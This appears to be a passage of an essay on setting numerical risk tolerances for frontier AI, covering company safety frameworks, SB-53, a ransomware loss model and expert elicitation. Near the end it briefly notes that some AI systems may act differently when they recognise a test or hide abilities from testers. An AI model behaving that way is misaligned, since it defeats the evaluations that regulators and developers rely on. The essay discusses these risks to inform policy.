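Developers of the most capable AI systems also use graded responses, but they base them on what a model can do rather than on how often it is likely to cause harm. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks describing how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their models. A typical framework sets capability thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company tightens its security or restricts what users can do with the model. The rule does not depend on how often such help would lead to an attack or how many people would die.

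### Harms without frequencies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company gave a tolerable probability for a specified harm, and none documented how it set its tolerance. Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, which also builds quantitative risk models and so has an interest in companies needing them, but anyone can check the main finding against the frameworks.

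Some companies do put numbers on the harm. So does California's SB-53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a framework.

| Source | People harmed | Or financial damage | Tolerated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | None stated |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None stated |
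| SB-53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | None stated |

Dividing the money by the number of people gives $10 million per death for xAI and about $100 million per victim for OpenAI, so the companies differ even on how a financial loss compares with a death. California's SB-53 uses the same number of people, 50, as HSE's criterion for major accidents, but HSE attached a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year to it, while SB-53 refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk.

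In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing may happen at most once in a billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI capability threshold captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside factors. The number of people who would attempt an attack, or the strength of their victims' defences, can change while the model stays the same. The advantage of basing thresholds on capabilities is that a company can test for them, although a test may miss abilities that better tools or more attempts would bring out.

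Developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires criteria for acceptable risk and a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues say the margin should allow for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the tests and users getting round safeguards. But the Code lets a developer express the risk as a word such as "moderate", a matrix or a probability distribution. An outsider can hardly check a margin below "moderate", and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often left the margin out.

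SB-53 may discourage developers from setting precise risk limits, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A company that promised to keep the yearly probability of a stated harm below 1 in 10,000 would run a much greater risk of a fine than one that promised to avoid "severe" harm, because it would give the authorities a definite limit to enforce.

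Several researchers want AI risk tolerances to be explicit numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that tolerances eventually be products of probability and severity, and that regulators set them through democratic procedures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends including margins of safety and having many interested groups help set the thresholds. A product of probability and severity treats a rare disaster and frequent small accidents as equal, a drawback that Kaplan and Garrick saw in expected deaths.

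*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a theoretical paper, applies an F–N limit to AI in the form F × N^α ≤ k. It concludes that the acceptable probability of a catastrophe falls towards zero as systems become capable of greater harm. On the extended British line, an accident that killed all eight billion people would have to be rarer than once in 800 billion years. No evidence could show that a system meets such a limit. The Bureau of Reclamation avoided this problem for dams by levelling off its guideline at 10⁻⁶ per year, and a line for AI would need a similar floor or a separate rule for the largest harms.

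### A model of ransomware losses

Applying a numerical tolerance also requires a risk estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is intended to extend the method to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI systems and harmful manipulation.

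One of the nine scenarios concerns ransomware. Groups of about ten criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software, copy the companies' files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The expected loss is a product of four factors:

loss per year = groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

For a world without useful AI, the team's best estimates were 10 groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success, which gives expected damage of $102 million a year. The data behind these figures are limited. Three ways of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the team chose 200 because it trusted the first method most.

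Experts then judged how each factor would change if the criminals had AI that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks (standard sets of computer security problems). The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The team used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Each expert had to give 50 estimates with uncertainty ranges for this one scenario. One expert put a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for a factor regardless of the task's difficulty.

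Because experts are scarce, the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower.

A simulation combined the estimates, taking all the factors in each draw from one expert. If an expert was pessimistic about several factors, those pessimistic estimates were therefore used together, which preserves some of the shared error that independent draws would lose. Murray and colleagues hoped such results would help policymakers set risk thresholds, but they advised against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

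### Three tests against an invented limit

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator capped the expected loss from this kind of ransomware at $500 million a year. Murray and colleagues published the simulated experts' estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles of the loss. The medians, means and probabilities in the table come from lognormal distributions fitted to those percentiles.

| Expected loss per year | Criminals with the best AI of October 2025 | Criminals with AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
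|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $9 million | $30 million |
| Median | $124 million, passes | $297 million, passes |
| Mean | $452 million, passes | $777 million, fails |
| 95th percentile | $1,749 million, fails | $2,910 million, fails |
| Chance of exceeding $500 million | 19% | 35% |

The loss with the AI of 2025 passes the mean test but fails the 95th percentile test. The loss with the stronger AI fails both, although its median is still well below the limit.

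With a single limit, a 5 per cent crossing test gives the same verdicts as the 95th percentile test. The two tests could differ if the regulator set a separate limit for each of the nine kinds of attack. The difference would depend on how far the nine estimates share errors. The estimates probably share many, since all nine models rely on the same simulated experts and the same two benchmarks.

The pass on the mean test is fragile because about half of the fitted mean comes from the highest 5 per cent of values, and the published percentiles do not show how high those values go. A distribution with the same percentiles and a longer tail would fail. Publishing the mean itself would show whether the pass holds.

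Murray and colleagues' table gives the peak of the distribution for the AI of 2025, which is $103 million. The $102 million for a world without AI is a different statistic, so the near match is a coincidence and doesn't show that AI adds nothing to the loss. Their comparison of means shows an increase.

The choice of experts could matter more than the choice of test. The human panel expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated panel did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the losses in the first column were ten times as high, the mean would be nine times the invented limit and even the median would fail. Disagreement on this scale between chemical-risk consultancies led the Dutch government to prescribe the calculation.

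### Probabilities of catastrophe from an expert panel

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about much larger harms: how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming that companies and governments carry on as before, the experts gave the highest probability, 21.5 per cent, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. Even with pragmatic countermeasures, they still put five of the 24 risks above 10 per cent.

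The study gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for the highest figure. Like the confidence limit in the rule for the New Mexico waste repository, this interval mainly reflects sample size. A larger panel would narrow it even if all the experts shared the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They use 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks, not as a limit.

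The probabilities cannot be plotted on an F–N diagram, because a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and a pandemic that kills a million people fall into the same category. Defining the category this way implies a value of $100,000 per death, a hundredth of xAI's figure. The 24 probabilities also cannot be added together, because a single disaster could belong to several of the risks. The panel's results are better suited to deciding which risks to model first.

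### What a tolerance would have to specify

In the ransomware model, the peak of the distribution and its 95th percentile differ by a factor of 17, so a limit of "$500 million a year" is incomplete until the regulator says which statistic must meet it. For next year's expected losses, the mean is the best choice, for the same reason as at a chemical site. A high percentile is easier to justify for irreversible decisions, such as approving the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because nobody can recall every copy. A regulator that uses a high percentile should not also demand a safety margin for the same uncertainty, or the caution will accumulate, as it did in the assessments of houses in Groningen.

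The scope of the limit matters just as much. Aviation regulators count catastrophic failures per flight hour. If a billion people each used an AI system for an hour a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours of use would permit one every day. A yearly limit for the whole world avoids this problem but requires deciding whose risk counts towards it.

The ransomware losses, for instance, come from all the criminals in the scenario, whichever company's AI they use. If five companies offer similar models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, because the criminals would switch to another. In 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both had clauses that let the company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk. If ten successive releases each add 10 per cent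 to the existing risk, they multiply it by 2.6. A limit for the whole industry would prevent this, but somebody would have to divide it among the developers, including any that enter the market later.

A regulator could prescribe part of the calculation. The number of criminal groups and the damage per attack do not depend on which developer does the calculation, so all developers could use the same values. Each would then supply evidence about its own model's abilities and safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed that criminals have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, and suggested adding a factor for the chance that they get past the safeguards. A developer would gain most from being optimistic about this factor, since claiming that safeguards stop nine in ten criminals cuts the losses attributed to the model tenfold. The regulator would need the power to substitute its own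 value, as EPA did for 24 parameters at the New Mexico repository.

For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise identifies standardisation as what is still needed. Methods for estimating how much AI helps an attacker already exist, but they measure different things. RAND, an American research institute, compared whole attack plans written with and without AI and in 2024 found no significant difference for the models of that time. Anthropic's trials covered most of the steps but took place only in the laboratory, and outsiders cannot repeat them. If a limit accepted either method, developers could choose which one to use.

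The rule should also specify what happens if only part of the uncertainty band exceeds the limit. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to decisions as important as pausing development. A firmer rule might say that if the mean estimate is within the limit but the 95th percentile exceeds it, the developer may release the model only to vetted users until a study with a fixed deadline narrows the range. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes a risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, above which somebody must act. The threshold should be lower than the tolerance, because studies and new safeguards take time.

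With estimates this uncertain, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. The estimated ransomware loss with the AI of 2025 has a 5th percentile of about $9 million and a 95th percentile of about $1.7 billion. For any limit between these values, a developer could not show with 95 per cent confidence that the loss was below the limit, nor could a regulator show with the same confidence that it was above. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* favours an "affirmative safety" approach, which puts the burden on the developer, as the rule for the New Mexico repository did.

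### Where the analogy with hazardous sites weakens

Chemical and nuclear analysts have failure records for valves, pipes and pumps, even if nobody has seen the disaster they are trying to prevent. The cyber models have comparable data from breach reports and victim surveys. For an AI-assisted biological attack, the probabilities of the individual steps are expert judgements that nobody can check against outcomes. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the NRC's successful use of expert judgement as a precedent, but the NRC's experts filled gaps in a large body of operating experience.

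The absence of an AI catastrophe so far provides little reassurance. Three years without one would rule out only frequencies above one a year, with 95 per cent confidence, and would be evidence mostly about the models in use at the time.

AI systems change much faster than chemical plants. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the ransomware model. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent. The Dutch procedure for updating a prescribed calculation would be far too slow to keep up. Murray and colleagues partly solved the problem by estimating losses at several levels of ability in advance, so that assessing a new AI system requires only new test results. But the other inputs also go out of date. Average payouts to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025,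 after a police operation against the group.

Attackers also respond to safeguards, unlike a corroding pipe. If a developer blocks one method, criminals try another, so the frequency an analyst estimates today depends partly on the rule it will be used to enforce. The ransomware model leaves out defenders' reactions as well, which could make its loss estimates too high. Some AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test, or hide abilities from testers, which analysts of gas tanks have not had to allow for.

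Shared errors may be a worse problem for AI than for chemical plants, because AI developers use similar training and testing methods. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance of three or more catastrophes in a year is then about 0.01 per cent. Now suppose they all rely on the same safety method, which has a 10 per cent chance of not working. If it fails, each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and if it works, the chance is zero. Each developer's mean chance is still 1 per cent, but the chance of three or more catastrophes in a year is 0.7 per cent, about sixty times higher.

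The most serious gap may be in the list of scenarios. Murray and colleagues state that their method cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack, and no company scored above 10 per cent for its efforts to find unknown kinds of risk. Even the fuel industry, with decades of experience, did not foresee the Buncefield explosion.

### Using numbers before the data are good

Supporters of numerical tolerances reply that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then find it hard to notice if the standard slips. Murray and colleagues add that published estimates let experts see exactly where they disagree. The European benchmark exercise on ammonia only partly supports this, because common assumptions almost removed the disagreement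 about one pipe but left large disagreements about other equipment.

Ziosi and colleagues warn of false precision, especially when officials use scores to compare very different risks. A limit also gives developers a reason to choose inputs that lower their estimates. Murray and colleagues had reasons for both 150 and 200 attempts per group, but choosing the lower figure would cut the estimated ransomware loss by a quarter. A developer with a mean of $600 million could then report $450 million and pass the invented limit without changing its model or safeguards.

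This objection is strong against a pass-or-fail limit when the developer does the calculation, but much weaker against requiring developers to publish their estimates and inputs, because critics can then see which number changed. The NRC took a similar middle course when it adopted numerical safety goals for reactors without making them licensing requirements, and its analysts had better data then than AI developers have now.

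Cyberattacks are the most promising place to start setting numeric tolerances, since new reports of breaches and ransom payments can show within a year or two that an estimate was wrong. Biological weapons and loss of control have no such check, so for those risks a capability threshold with a generous margin is easier to defend than a calculated frequency, provided the developer says in advance what it will do when a model reaches the threshold.
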